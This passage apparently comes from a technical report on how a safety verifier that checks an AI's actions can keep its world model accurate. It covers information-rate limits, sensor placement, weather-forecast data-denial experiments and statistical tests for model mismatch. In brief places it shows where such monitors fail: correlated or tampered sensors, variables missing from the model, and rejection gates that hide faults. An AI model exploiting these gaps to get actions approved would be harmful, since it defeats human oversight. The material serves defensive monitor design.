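where r is the smallest number of readings in each period whose loss would hide a direction. With m = 2, r = 1 and |λ| = 2, this gives 1/16.

A system with several cycles has to meet the strictest of their limits. If a third variable tripled at each step and contributed to the same sensor reading, that variable alone would tolerate a loss rate of up to 1/9, but the pair with factors 2 and −2 would still limit the system to 1/16. Checking only the fastest-growing error would therefore miss the stricter limit.

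Irregular timing removes the problem. Park and Sahai let the sensor shift each reading by a small random time that the estimator also knows. The readings no longer fall into two repeating kinds, so almost any two together carry information about both directions. The permitted loss rate then returns to the value set by the largest growth factor alone, 1/4 in the example. Non-random shifts also work, such as shifting reading n by the fractional part of n√2. If the sensor cannot change its timing, it can send a varying mixture of its present and previous readings.

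In theory, any amount of jitter is enough. But the theorem guarantees only a bounded error, and very small shifts would presumably make the two directions hard to separate in noisy data. Jitter also cannot help if the sensor never carries information about a growing direction.

### How many bits per step

Readings carry different amounts of information, from a single yes or no to a number with many digits. The **data-rate theorem** gives the least information per step that can keep the error bounded. Suppose an estimator knows only that a variable lies in a range of width w, and that one step later the range has grown to aw. A message of R bits can identify which of 2ᴿ equal parts contains the variable, which reduces the width to aw/2ᴿ. This is narrower than the original range only if R is greater than log₂ a.

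When several variables grow, their requirements add up:

R > Σ log₂ |λᵢ|, summed over all growth factors larger than 1 in size

A variable that grows by a factor of 1.2 per step needs 0.26 bits per step, or one bit per doubling time. The pair with factors 2 and −2 needs two bits per step. Variables whose errors shrink add nothing to the required rate. Park and Sahai credit the theorem for bounded disturbances to Baillieul and to Tatikonda and colleagues, and its extension to Gaussian disturbances to Nair.

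As with lost readings, staying just above the limit can leave a large error. Suppose disturbances widen the range by d at every step and the growth factor is 1.2. With one bit per step, the range settles at 2.5d just before each message. Sending three bits every ten steps averages 0.3 bits per step, which is still above the limit of 0.26, but the range settles at about 115d just before each message.

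The theorem also assumes an ideal sender that measures the whole state, has access to the receiver's current estimate and sends only the bits that most reduce the uncertainty. Ordinary sensors send raw readings, many of which repeat what the model already predicts. The theorem therefore gives a lower limit on the bits needed, and a sensor network that sends far more may still fail if few of them describe the directions in which errors grow.

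If the channel is unreliable, its average capacity alone does not determine whether the estimation error stays bounded. Park and Sahai recount an earlier result by Sahai and colleagues that delay also matters, because errors keep growing while a message waits to get through. The lost readings above are an extreme case. Each reading could carry any number of bits, but the mean variance still grew without limit when too many were lost.

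### Data rates for chaotic systems

In a nonlinear system, errors can grow faster in some states than in others, so the growth factors to add up are not fixed. *Remote state estimation problem* (Kawan, Matveev and Pogromsky, 2020) distinguishes two goals with different minimum rates.

The weaker goal is to keep the error below any chosen limit, if the initial error is small enough. The minimum rate for this is the **topological entropy**. To calculate it, one counts the trajectories needed for every possible trajectory to stay close to one of them for a time t. This number grows roughly as 2^(ht), where h is the entropy in bits per unit of time.

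This goal allows the initial error to be far smaller than the later one, which is little use to a verifier whose instruments have a fixed accuracy. The stronger goal is to keep the error within a fixed multiple of its initial size at all times. The minimum rate for that is the **restoration entropy**, which is never smaller than the topological entropy and usually larger. It is also enough to make the error shrink exponentially at some rate. *On the relation between topological entropy and restoration entropy* (2018) extends the concept from systems that change continuously to those that change in steps.

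Restoration entropy measures how much information it takes to return to the original accuracy. Start with a small ball of possible states with radius δ. After a time t, the dynamics have stretched the ball in some directions and squeezed it in others. Count how many balls of the original radius would cover the result. A message has to say which of these contains the actual state, so it needs the logarithm of that number in bits. For very small balls, this leads to

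h = lim (1/t) maxₓ Σ max{0, log₂ αᵢ(t, x)}, as t grows without limit

Here αᵢ(t, x) are the factors by which a small ball around the state x stretches along its axes in time t. The maximum over x means the starting state with the fastest growth sets the rate.

In *A subgradient algorithm for data-rate optimization in the remote state estimation problem*, Kawan, Hafstein and Giesl (2021) apply this to the Lorenz system, three equations that began as a simplified model of heated air and became the standard example of chaos. With the usual parameters, the system's restoration entropy is 17.06 bits per unit of model time.

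The figure of 17.06 bits per time unit is high for this system. Over a long run, small errors in the Lorenz system grow on average by only about 1.3 bits per time unit, doubling every 0.77 time units. The higher figure comes from the state in which the air is at rest, an unstable balance near which errors double in 0.06 time units. The system seldom comes close to that state, but an observer who must never lose accuracy has to be ready for it.

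The doubling formula needs the same caution, because an interval based on the average doubling time may be more than ten times too long in the states where errors grow fastest. A verifier could use the average most of the time only if it could recognise those states in advance and observe more often as the system approached them.

Restoration entropy has another advantage over topological entropy when a verifier's rules are slightly wrong. Kawan, Matveev and Pogromsky show that an upper estimate of restoration entropy calculated for one model stays almost valid for any model close enough to it. Topological entropy can change abruptly when a parameter changes slightly, and is hard to compute.

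Computing restoration entropy is easier, but only for small systems. The method of Kawan, Hafstein and Giesl starts with the ordinary measure of distance between states, which gives an upper limit of 24.4 bits for the Lorenz system. It then adjusts this measure, which can vary from state to state, until the limit stops falling. After 15 minutes on a 64-core computer, the result agreed with the exact value to ten digits. For the Hénon map, a chaotic system with two variables, the theoretical bounds are 0.94 and 1.70 bits per step, and the method lowered the upper one to 1.43.

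In each round, however, the program has to search a grid for the state with the fastest growth. For the three Lorenz variables, the grid had 2.5 million points. A system of 30 variables would need 10³⁰ points, even with only ten per variable. For a power grid or the atmosphere, designers would have to settle for rough upper limits or growth rates measured in simulations, which may miss the worst state.

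All these rates only keep the error from growing. Recovering from an outage within a set time requires a higher rate. *Exponential state estimation, entropy and Lyapunov exponents* (Kawan, 2016) studies the rate needed to make the error shrink at a chosen speed. A variable whose errors grow by a factor of 1.2 per step needs 0.26 bits per step to hold its error steady and 1.26 to halve it at every step. Even a stable variable can need observing if its error must shrink faster than it would unobserved. In one of Kawan's examples, the error decays as e⁻ᵗ without observation, and making it shrink as e⁻²ᵗ requires about 1.4 bits per unit of time.

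## How much of the world must be observed?

ECMWF measures only a small part of its model's state, yet its estimate of the full state stays close to the real atmosphere. Some gaps in coverage are harmless because measurements of other variables fill them or because errors there die out on their own, but gaps where errors persist or grow are dangerous.

### Observability and detectability

A system is **observable** if readings taken over a period determine its full state. One instrument can be enough for several variables. Suppose a ship's state consists of its eastward position p and the speed c of a steady current. From one hour to the next,

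p(k+1) = p(k) + c(k)

c(k+1) = c(k)

A navigator who fixes the ship's position twice, an hour apart, gets p and p + c. The difference, c, is the current, so position fixes alone reveal both variables. An instrument that measured only the current would read c every time, wherever the ship was. The position would then be unobservable, and any error in the estimate of it would last forever.

Observability has a simple test when the rules are linear. Suppose the matrix M moves a state of n variables forward one step and H converts the state into readings. The blocks H, HM, HM² and so on up to HMⁿ⁻¹ show how successive readings depend on the starting state. The system is observable if these blocks, stacked together, have n independent rows. Position fixes pass the test because they give the independent rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), while readings of the current fail because they give (0, 1) twice.

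**Detectability** is a weaker requirement. A system is detectable if every error that the readings miss shrinks to zero. For example, a system might have two tanks and a level gauge on only one. The other tank receives a known inflow and loses half its contents every hour through a drain. No reading shows its level, but if the model's estimate starts 1,000 litres too high, it will be 500 litres too high after an hour and about 1 litre too high after ten. If the drain were closed, the error would stay at 1,000 litres and the system would not be detectable.

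However, detectability guarantees an accurate estimate only in the long run. A verifier that checks an action after two hours must still allow for an error of 250 litres. The guarantee also depends on the model having the right drain rate.

Chaotic systems can have the same difficulty. Titi and Victor (2024), in *On the inadequacy of nudging data assimilation algorithms for non-dissipative systems*, studied the three-variable Lorenz system with two variables, X and Y, under continuous observation. The error w in the third variable, Z, then obeys

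dw/dt = −bw, so that w(t) = w(0) e⁻ᵇᵗ

The constant b sets how strongly Z is damped and is normally 8/3. In a simulation that started with each variable wrong by 10, all three errors fell to about a trillionth. When Titi and Victor set b to zero, the errors in X and Y still vanished, but the error in Z settled at around 10. More frequent readings of X and Y could not have helped, because both were already observed continuously.

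The choice of variable matters as well as the number. Titi and Victor cite a proof that, with normal damping, observing X alone or Y alone is enough to recover the whole Lorenz system, but observing Z alone isn't. In the equations, reversing the signs of both X and Y, which corresponds to air circulating the other way, leaves Z unchanged, so no series of Z readings could be used to tell which way the air is turning.

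### Errors settle into the growing directions

A large system may have thousands of variables but only a few unstable directions, which are combinations of those variables along which errors grow. There are usually also one or more neutral directions, in which errors on average neither grow nor shrink. In a well-observed system, the error of the state estimate ends up entirely within the unstable and neutral directions. Chen, Carrassi and Lucarini (2021) summarize this theory in *Inferring the instability of a dynamical system*.

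A two-variable example shows how this happens. One variable is multiplied by 1.2 at each step and the other by 0.5, with no process noise. An instrument with noise variance 1 measures only the growing variable. A Kalman filter's variance for that variable settles at 0.31 after each measurement. The unmeasured variable's variance falls to a quarter of its previous value at each step and soon becomes negligible. Adding a thousand more shrinking variables would not increase the long-run error.

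The proof for many variables assumes linear rules and a perfect model. The readings must carry information about every unstable direction, and information about neutral directions must keep accumulating without limit. The filter must also start with some uncertainty in all these directions, or it will never correct the errors there.

For nonlinear systems, the evidence comes from simulations. In their review of assimilation in chaotic systems, Carrassi and colleagues tested an ensemble Kalman filter on an atmospheric model with 20 variables, three unstable directions and one neutral one. The error fell sharply once the ensemble had five members, and larger ensembles did not reduce it further. Five members can represent four independent directions, because calculating their average uses up one.

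That test measured every variable, so it shows how many directions a filter must correct but not how many readings it needs. In another test, with ten variables, a particle filter was nearly as accurate with four readings aimed at the unstable and neutral directions as with all ten. The extra readings never made it less accurate.

Correcting the state estimate in too many directions can make it less accurate. Trevisan, D'Isidoro and Talagrand (2010), in *Four-dimensional variational assimilation in the unstable subspace*, let 4D-Var make corrections only in a chosen number of directions where errors grow fastest. Errors were smallest when that number roughly equalled the number of unstable and neutral directions, in which errors grow or stay about the same size. The restricted version was more accurate than standard 4D-Var for every window from one to five days. Each correction adds some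 measurement noise, and in directions where errors shrink, a perfect model would remove the error without a correction.

A system can need fewer sensors than it has unstable or neutral directions, because a filter can combine readings from different times. Under the classical definition of detectability, one position fix at a time is enough for the ship's two persistent variables. Frank and Zhuk (2017) derive a stricter rule in *A detectability criterion and data assimilation for non-linear differential equations*. It requires, at almost every moment separately, at least as many independent readings as there are directions in which errors don't shrink.

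Frank and Zhuk's simulations also show the value of taking more readings than the minimum. The test system had 18 variables and six directions in which errors didn't shrink. With six readings, the calculated recovery was so slow, and so sensitive to the initial error, that they used seven instead. All 100 trial runs then recovered the true state, but the last took 15 times as long as the 80th. With eight readings, every run recovered within 200 time units, compared with 1,500 for seven, even though the initial errors were ten times larger.

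### Slowly shrinking errors in an imperfect model

The result changes when the model has process noise, as any model of the real world does. Noise puts new errors into every direction at every step. If errors in an unobserved direction shrink by a factor a per step and the noise adds variance q, the variance settles at

q/(1 − a²)

This is 1.3q for a = 0.5 and about 50q for a = 0.99. The system is detectable in both cases, but in the second a typical error is seven times as large as the noise from one step.

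Chaotic systems can be worse than this formula suggests, because errors that shrink on average may grow for a while. Carrassi and colleagues describe a ten-variable example with three unstable directions and one neutral one. Without observations, the error variance in the fifth direction, which was stable, averaged about 800 times the variance that the noise added at each step. In the sixth direction, it averaged 28 times that variance. Correcting the fifth direction as well as the first four reduced the filter's largest error variance about tenfold.

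Systems that combine fast and slow processes have many such directions. A 36-variable model of the ocean and atmosphere had six unstable or neutral directions and ten more in which errors took at least four months to halve. Seven ensemble members could represent the first six directions, but the filter kept improving up to about 15 members.

A verifier's designers should therefore count every direction in which errors last longer than the time available before an action. If the verifier checks several actions a minute, an error that takes an hour to halve will barely shrink between checks.

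### One well-placed observation

In *Data assimilation as a nonlinear dynamical systems problem*, Carrassi, Ghil and colleagues (2008) tested how much the placement of observations matters, using a simplified model of the mid-latitude atmosphere with 15,000 variables. They treated one run of the model as the true weather and took noisy readings from it every six hours. The assimilation used the same model, so there was no model error.

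A fixed network covered 20 of the 64 north–south lines of grid points, just under a third of the area. In two of the experiments, the researchers added one more observation in the uncovered area, at a new place each time. The table shows how many unstable directions remained once assimilation was correcting the model. The error is relative to the model's natural variability.

| Observations and method | Unstable directions | Fastest doubling time | Error |
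|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 2.2 days | – |
| Fixed network, 3D-Var | 3 | 7.9 days | 0.321 |
| Fixed network and one adaptive observation, 3D-Var | 1 | about a year | about 0.16 |
| Fixed network and one adaptive observation, assimilated in the unstable subspace | 0 | – | 0.058 |

The fixed network observed a third of the area and stabilised 21 of the 24 directions. The remaining three still caused a large error. One extra reading halved it, and using that reading differently cut it by almost another two thirds.

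The researchers chose where to add an observation using a method called **breeding**. They ran a slightly altered copy of the state through the same forecasts and corrections as the original, and regularly scaled the difference between the two back to its initial size. The difference that remains is an error that the existing observations fail to control. They placed the extra observation where that error was largest.

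3D-Var spreads a correction according to fixed statistics. **Assimilation in the unstable subspace** instead makes the correction in the shape of the bred error. If e is that direction, h is how strongly the reading responds to an error along e, and c is the size of the correction per unit of innovation, the correction removes a fraction ch of the error. An error that grows by a factor Λ between observations is then multiplied by Λ(1 − ch) in each cycle, and it shrinks if

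ch > 1 − 1/Λ

A test of this condition used the Lorenz system near its unstable state of rest, where Λ was 3.26 and h was 0.91. The formula requires c to exceed 0.762 there. The error grew steadily at c = 0.76 and shrank steadily at c = 0.77.

The condition also shows that designers need to know how strongly the readings respond to each unstable direction, as well as whether they respond at all. Suppose errors grow by a factor of 1.2 and the sensor responds only weakly to them, with h = 0.01. To stop the growth, c must be at least 17, so a measurement error of one unit would move the estimate by at least 17 units. The system passes the test for observability, but the estimate is useless unless the instrument is extremely accurate.

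In a smaller model with 40 variables and 13 unstable directions, a single moving observation every three hours stabilised the whole system and kept the error at 1.4 per cent of natural variability. Hourly observations reduced the error to 0.9 per cent. One sensor can replace many if it is moved each time to where the uncontrolled error is largest.

These results are the best case, because the same model produced the "true" weather and located the growing errors. A model with wrong rules could send the sensor to the wrong place. The directions in which errors grow also change with the state, so the system has to keep recalculating them. Carrassi and colleagues point out in their review that this recalculation can cancel any saving in computation.

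Meteorologists have nevertheless used the idea, called **targeted observation**, since the 1990s. Field programmes such as FASTEX, which studied Atlantic storms, and the Winter Storm Reconnaissance flights collected extra measurements where calculations showed that forecast errors would grow fastest. A verifier might similarly point a camera at one part of a factory or query one machine on a network before it checks an action.

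### How closely must sensors be spaced?

For a continuous system such as a fluid, counting directions doesn't tell engineers how far apart to place the instruments. Mathematicians have obtained an answer for a simple assimilation method called **nudging**, which runs the model while continuously pulling it towards the readings. Azouani, Olson and Titi (2013), in *Continuous Data Assimilation Using General Interpolant Observables*, write it as

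dv/dt = F(v) + μ[I(u) − I(v)]

Here u is the true flow, v is the model's flow and F is the model's rules. I(u) is a coarse map of the true flow, made by interpolating between readings a distance h apart, and I(v) is the same kind of map of the model's flow. μ sets how strongly the readings correct the model. The method needs no covariance matrix, so it takes far less computation than a Kalman filter.

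The readings can correct only features larger than the spacing h. Errors in smaller features have to die out through viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, which damps small eddies faster than large ones. At scale h, the damping rate is roughly ν/h², where ν is the viscosity. The pull must be strong enough to overcome the growth of the large errors. But it also creates false detail at small scales, and viscosity has to remove that too. Apart from constants, the requirement is

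growth rate of large errors < μ < ν/h²

If the sensors are too far apart, ν/h² is smaller than the growth rate and no value of μ works, however large.

Azouani and colleagues prove how many sensors are enough for two-dimensional flow. Their bound depends on the Grashof number G, which measures how strongly outside forces drive the flow compared with its viscosity. In a square whose opposite edges join up, the model's error shrinks exponentially if the number of sensors is at least a constant times G(1 + log(1 + G)). By this bound, a flow driven ten times as hard needs slightly more than ten times as many sensors. For a region with solid walls, the proven bound grows with G², so the same increase in driving force requires a hundred times as many.

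These numbers are sufficient, but far fewer points can be enough. In *A Computational Study of a Data Assimilation Algorithm*, Gesho, Olson and Titi (2015) simulated a flow with G = 2,500,000, for which the theory suggests millions of measurement points. A 9 by 9 grid was enough, though an 8 by 8 grid failed at every strength of pull they tried unless they also smoothed the interpolated map.

With barely enough sensors, recovery is slow and works only for a narrow range of μ. With 81 sensors, the error took about 435 turns of a typical eddy to fall below one ten-billionth. Increasing the number to 100 cut this to 84 turns at the same μ and allowed a much wider range of μ to work.

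A designer would probably have to rely on such simulations, because proven bounds this loose would rule out almost any real sensor network. But a simulation covers only the cases tried. Gesho and colleagues used one flow, a perfect model and continuous, error-free readings, so real networks need more sensors than their simulations did.

Sensors don't always have to measure every quantity. *Abridged continuous data assimilation for the 2D Navier-Stokes equations* (2015) develops a version of nudging that needs measurements of only one of the two velocity components. Gesho and colleagues mention a proof that in a fluid heated from below, velocity readings are enough to recover the temperature.

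These results all depend on damping. Titi and Victor show that in a two-dimensional fluid without viscosity, infinitely many different flows can produce identical coarse readings. For example, the fluid might move in narrow side-by-side streams that flow alternately left and right. If the instruments measure only the average over many streams, they read zero however fast the streams move. Without viscosity the streams never slow down, so no assimilation method can recover their speed from those readings.

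Titi and Victor add that modellers often put a little artificial friction into their equations to keep the calculation stable. The model may then damp errors that would persist in the real system. If an engineer started two copies of such a model from different states and gave both the same readings, the copies could converge even though both missed something in the world. The engineer might then wrongly conclude that the readings covered enough of it. A learned world model may not have the right damping either.

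### What forecasters lose when observations stop

Forecasters can't compare their analyses with a known truth, as researchers can in these simulations. To find out what an instrument contributes, they run **data-denial experiments**, in which they repeat the assimilation for a past period without one type of observation and see how much worse the forecasts become.

ECMWF published a set of these in 2026. The experiments covered June to August 2022 and December 2022 to February 2023. One run used the full observing system. Four others each left out one group:

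- all measurements made on the spot, by weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys;
- microwave readings from satellites, which came from 17 instruments;
- infrared readings from satellites;
- radio occultation, which measures how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites.

The researchers used the state from each run to start ten-day forecasts every 12 hours with both the physics-based IFS and the AI model AIFS. They compared the forecasts with ECMWF's operational analyses and ignored the first day, when forecast and analysis may share errors.

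Losing any of these types of observation made both models significantly worse. Losing on-the-spot measurements did the most damage north of the tropics, because most of those instruments are there, while losing microwave readings did the most damage south of the tropics. An instrument's value therefore depends on what else covers the same area, so a single global ranking would be misleading.

The AI model's errors generally grew by a larger percentage than the physics-based model's, and by up to twice as much in the tropics. The researchers suggest that a model with smaller errors of its own may be more sensitive to errors in the starting state. They also suggest that leaving out a whole group of instruments may have contributed by changing the character of the analyses. AIFS had already proved sensitive to such a change in the 2026 upgrade. AIFS was still more accurate, because its errors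 with full data were mostly 10 to 25 per cent lower and the extra increase was smaller than that advantage.

Both reasons apply to a verifier. Improving its world model would not reduce the need for observation and might make gaps in coverage more harmful. Its designers would also have to test a learned model with some sensors missing, since good results with every sensor working don't show how the model behaves in an outage.

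On-the-spot measurements are a small share of all observations, but they account for around 30 per cent of the reduction in short-range forecast error, according to Dahoui, McNally and Kuscu's *Evolution of observations usage in the ECMWF Operational atmospheric NWP system*. That figure comes from dividing the total reduction among the observations actually used. It doesn't mean that forecasts would be 30 per cent worse without these measurements, because other instruments would partly make up for the loss.

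This overlap protects against single failures. An earlier ECMWF report describes experiments in which removing one satellite system had a much smaller effect than removing all satellite data. The effect of losing several systems is therefore not simply the sum of the effects of losing each one. If two sensors can substitute for each other, a test that removes either one may show little harm, even though losing both would be disastrous. A verifier's designers would have to test removing sensors in groups that could fail together, such as those that share a power supply or a network connection.

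The results also go out of date. Bormann, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) describe an earlier round in which ECMWF tested two four-month periods between 2016 and 2018. The full system then used about 20 million observations a day, compared with the 60 million now available. An instrument that was vital then could be replaceable now, or the other way round.

Observations are sometimes lost without a planned experiment, as when airlines grounded most of their aircraft in spring 2020 and the number of aircraft weather reports fell by more than half. The effect is hard to measure by comparing forecasts from before and after the drop, because the weather was different and some months are easier to forecast than others. The observing system was also changing in other ways, since ECMWF had begun using winds from the European satellite Aeolus that January. A denial experiment avoids both problems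 by running the same months twice, with and without the observations being tested.

Aeolus, which operated from 2018 to 2023, measured wind directly with a laser. In ECMWF's trials, it reduced errors in wind forecasts two to three days ahead by about 2 per cent in parts of the tropics and the polar regions, which is a lot for one instrument among dozens. Few other instruments measure wind at different heights over the tropical oceans, and near the equator forecasters can't easily infer the wind from temperature and pressure.

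In spring 2025, staff shortages led the US National Weather Service to stop or reduce balloon launches at around ten of its roughly 90 stations. ECMWF's experiment without any on-the-spot data gives a loose upper limit on the average harm, since the cuts removed only a tiny part of those data. But an average over a hemisphere and several months can hide a serious error in the forecast of one storm downwind of an affected station. A verifier has to prevent individual accidents, so the worst cases matter more than the average.

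### Why extra observations bring smaller gains

When several instruments measure the same quantity with independent errors of equal size, the error of their average falls with the square root of their number. A second instrument reduces it by 29 per cent, but an eighteenth reduces it by less than 3 per cent. If the instruments share part of their error, the gains shrink sooner, because averaging does not remove the shared part.

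An additional satellite can still be worthwhile if it passes over places at times when the others don't. ECMWF began using the Arctic Weather Satellite, a small satellite with a microwave instrument, in July 2025, when many similar instruments were already in orbit. In tests, its readings improved forecasts of wind and pressure patterns in the southern hemisphere up to four days ahead.

More data can also make an analysis worse. Meteorological Technology International reports on ECMWF's use of Mode-S data, which come from signals that aircraft send to air traffic control. Reports along busy routes are very dense, so forecasters thin them out. In tests on June to August 2022, adding the data with the old thinning method increased the error of short-range temperature forecasts in the northern hemisphere, but adding them with a new method reduced it at all heights.

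The old thinning probably left in too many readings with shared errors. Suppose the forecast has error variance 0.5, and 25 readings all contain the same error, with variance 1. The right weight for their average is one third, which would lower the variance to 0.33. A filter that treats the 25 errors as independent assigns the average a variance of 0.04 and gives it a weight of 0.93. The filter then computes a variance of 0.04 for its new estimate, but the actual variance is 0.86, which is worse than the forecast alone.

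A verifier that reads thousands of similar sensors could easily treat their errors as independent when they are not. Twenty-five cameras with the same faulty software provide only as much evidence as one camera, and the error would be worse if an AI had tampered with them.

### Variables the model does not contain

Every method described so far takes the list of variables as given, so all of them can show perfect coverage even when the model is missing a variable. The observability test uses the model's own matrices, breeding finds growing errors by disturbing the model's own state, and denial experiments score only quantities that the analysis includes.

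Suppose a verifier's model of a power grid contains the voltage and current on every line, and instruments measure them all accurately every second. A repair crew begins work on a line that is switched off, but the model has no variable for people near a line. An AI asks to switch the line back on, and the verifier approves because every voltage and current would stay within its limits. Adding voltage sensors or reading them more often would not have prevented the approval.

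The repair crew changes no voltage or current, so it is missing from the innovations, as the unlit fishing boat in the ship's path was.

Before counting sensors, designers would therefore have to list, for each harm the safety specification rules out, the facts that must hold for an action to be safe. Each fact needs a variable in the model and a way of observing it. This applies even to variables whose errors never grow, such as whether anyone is standing next to the line. The verifier needs this information before it can approve switching on the power.

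## How can a verifier tell that its model no longer matches the world?

The model predicts each observation before it arrives, so every observation tests the model. A single wrong prediction proves little, since even a correct model makes random errors. But if a model has the right rules and the right estimate of its own uncertainty, its errors have a known average, a known spread and no pattern over time. Errors that don't fit this description are a sign that something is wrong.

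### Testing the innovations

Mehra and Peschon (1971), in *An innovations approach to fault detection and diagnosis in dynamic systems*, applied the idea to finding faults, and engineers still use it. Chen, Heckman and colleagues (2018), in *Weak in the NEES?*, set out what the innovations of a Kalman filter should look like if all its matrices are right. They average zero, they are uncorrelated from one time to the next, and their covariance matches the one that the filter computes,

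S = H Pᶠ Hᵀ + R

which is the forecast's uncertainty plus the instrument's. The **normalized innovation squared** combines all the readings taken at one time into a single number:

ε = dᵀ S⁻¹ d

Here d is the list of innovations. For a single reading, ε is the squared innovation divided by its predicted variance, so it averages 1, and for n readings it averages n. If the errors are Gaussian, ε follows the chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom, and standard tables give the threshold for any chosen false-alarm rate.

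In the one-variable Kalman filter from earlier, the forecast variance settles at 1.95 and the instrument's variance is 1, so S is 2.95. An engineer who accepts false alarms on 1 per cent of readings sets the threshold at 6.63. If the forecast is 6 and the reading is 7.5, ε is 1.5²/2.95 = 0.76, which is well below the threshold. A reading of 11 gives 5²/2.95 = 8.5 and raises an alarm.

With several readings, ε also depends on whether their innovations match the expected correlation. Suppose two thermometers in one room have innovations with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If both read 1.5 degrees above the forecast, ε is 2.4. If one reads 1.5 degrees high and the other 1.5 degrees low, ε is 45. This is far above the 1 per cent threshold of 9.2 for two readings, although neither reading would raise an alarm alone.

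A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is too high for a verifier that checks often. At one check per second, it would produce 864 false alarms a day. Raising the threshold to 23.9 would cut that to about one every 12 days, but an innovation in the one-variable filter would then have to exceed 8.4 to raise an alarm.

Averaging successive values of ε is a better way to find a small, lasting fault. If the filter is right, the average of 20 values exceeds 1.88 only 1 per cent of the time. ε averages 3.3 for the earlier filter, which wrongly assumed no process noise, so 20 readings would usually reveal the fault.

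The test that Chen and colleagues describe has both an upper and a lower limit. An average above the upper limit means that the filter is overconfident, and an average below the lower limit means that it is underconfident.

### What different faults look like

The same one-variable filter shows how faults leave different traces. The last column gives the correlation between successive innovations after subtracting their average.

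| Fault | Average innovation | Average of ε | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A constant push of 1 per step, missing from the rules | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Process noise assumed to be 0 instead of 1 | 0 | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| Process noise assumed to be 4 instead of 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Instrument noise assumed to be 1 instead of 4 | 0 | 2.8 | −0.2 |

A missing push is easiest to detect from the average innovation. After ten readings, an average of 1.7 is about three times its standard error. The average of ε over the same ten readings would usually stay below 2.3, its 1 per cent threshold, so a verifier that watched only ε would probably miss the fault at that stage.

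Setting the process noise too low and underestimating the instrument's noise raise ε by similar amounts but need different remedies. The two can be distinguished by the correlation between successive innovations. If the process noise is set too low, the filter lags behind the variable, so successive innovations tend to have the same sign. If the instrument is noisier than assumed, the filter moves too far towards each random error, so the next innovation tends to have the opposite sign.

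Wrong dynamics can produce innovations that depend on the state. Suppose the filter uses a growth factor of 1.1 when the true one is 1.2. As the variable grows, the innovations average about 12 per cent of its current value. That is 0.6 when the variable is 5, which is hard to distinguish from noise, but 6 when it is 50. A model can therefore pass its tests in ordinary conditions and fail in extreme ones, where a verifier may need it most.

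Some model faults affect the innovations only at certain frequencies. *Optimal state estimation for cavity optomechanical systems* (2015) reports a laboratory test of a Kalman filter for a mechanical device coupled to laser light. The innovations averaged close to zero and had the expected bell-shaped distribution. But their power spectrum, which shows how strongly they vary at each frequency, went outside its 95 per cent band at features the filter's model didn't include.

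All these tests can mislead if they skip the readings the filter rejected. Many systems discard any reading whose ε is above a limit, much as ECMWF's quality control drops readings too far from the forecast. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) proves that the remaining innovations are smaller than the usual reference values even when the filter is perfect. With one reading at a time and a limit that should pass 95 per cent of readings, the average ε falls from 1 to 0.76.

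This shrinkage can hide a serious fault. Suppose the filter with no assumed process noise applied such a limit and its errors stayed as large as in the table. The accepted readings would have an average ε of about 1.1, which would seem normal to anyone who expects 1. The fault would still show in the rejection rate, because the filter would discard 28 per cent of readings instead of 5.

Automatic tuning can make this worse. If software adjusts the assumed instrument noise to fit only the accepted readings, it sets the noise too low. This tightens the limit, so the filter rejects more valid readings. In a tracking simulation, Or avoided most of this problem by dividing ε by the expected shrinkage before using it for tuning.

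### Scoring predictions of distinct outcomes

Innovation tests suit measurements with bell-shaped errors. Many formally verified models instead give probabilities for distinct outcomes, such as whether a valve opens on command. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check such models while a system runs. "Alignment" here refers to how well a model fits the world, not to an AI's goals.

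The monitor scores each prediction against the state that follows. One suitable score is the Brier score, which is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if not). Suppose a model predicts that a valve has a 90 per cent chance of opening and a 10 per cent chance of sticking. If the valve opens, the score is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If it sticks, the score is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. Over many predictions, the score averages about 0.18 if the model is right and 0.50 if the valve really sticks 30 per cent of the time.

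The monitor keeps a running average of the scores with an interval around it. An ordinary 95 per cent interval is valid at one time chosen in advance, and someone who looks at it after every action will find it wrong far more than 5 per cent of the time. Henzinger and colleagues use a **confidence sequence**, a series of intervals that all contain the true average expected score, at every step of an unlimited run, with a chosen probability such as 95 per cent. After t steps, the interval extends on each side of the average by

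w = [√(2.13Vg + 1.76r²g²) + 1.33rg]/t, where g = 2 ln(π ln V/√6) + ln(2/δ)

V is the larger of 1 and the sum of squared differences between each score and the average of the scores before it. r is the range of possible scores, which is 2 for the Brier score, and δ is the permitted probability of error. For the valve that sticks 30 per cent of the time, the interval excludes 0.18 after about 200 operations.

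The guarantee requires a score with an upper and a lower limit, and the world's probabilities must already be fixed when the model makes its prediction. The monitor also has to observe the full state, which is realistic for many computer programs but for few physical systems. The computation is fast enough to be practical, since a step took about 260 microseconds on an Apple M2 Pro processor even with a million possible outcomes.

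Outside simple cases like the valve, it may be unclear what average score is good enough. A differential version of the monitor instead compares two models on the same observations and chooses between them once the interval for the difference in their scores excludes zero. Henzinger and colleagues tested it on eight benchmark systems, comparing damaged models with several reference models. When they inverted the damaged model's probabilities, the monitor reached a decision after 29 to 78 observations on average. When they only added some noise to the probabilities, most decisions took 63 to 562 observations. In 4 of the 32 comparisons with noisy models, the monitor had not reached a decision after 1,000 observations, and in three of those the reference was the true system.

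A verifier needs some predictions to be more accurate than others, so another version lets users give more weight to the predictions that a safety proof relies on. In one test, the proof assumed that the system would never leave a set of safe states. Putting most of the weight on predictions about leaving that set revealed the mismatch earlier than the unweighted average did.

### Betting against the model

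A verifier's model may also give a range for each probability instead of a single value, for example to allow for uncertainty about people's behaviour. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) developed monitors for such **robust models** in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*. An alarm means that the observations are hard to explain with any of the probabilities in the range.

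In this method, an imaginary gambler starts with one coin and bets everything at each step on what will happen next. The bets must be fair, meaning that the expected return per coin is at most one under every probability the model allows. If the model is right, the chance that the gambler's fortune ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm when the fortune reaches 20 coins, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent however long the monitor runs.

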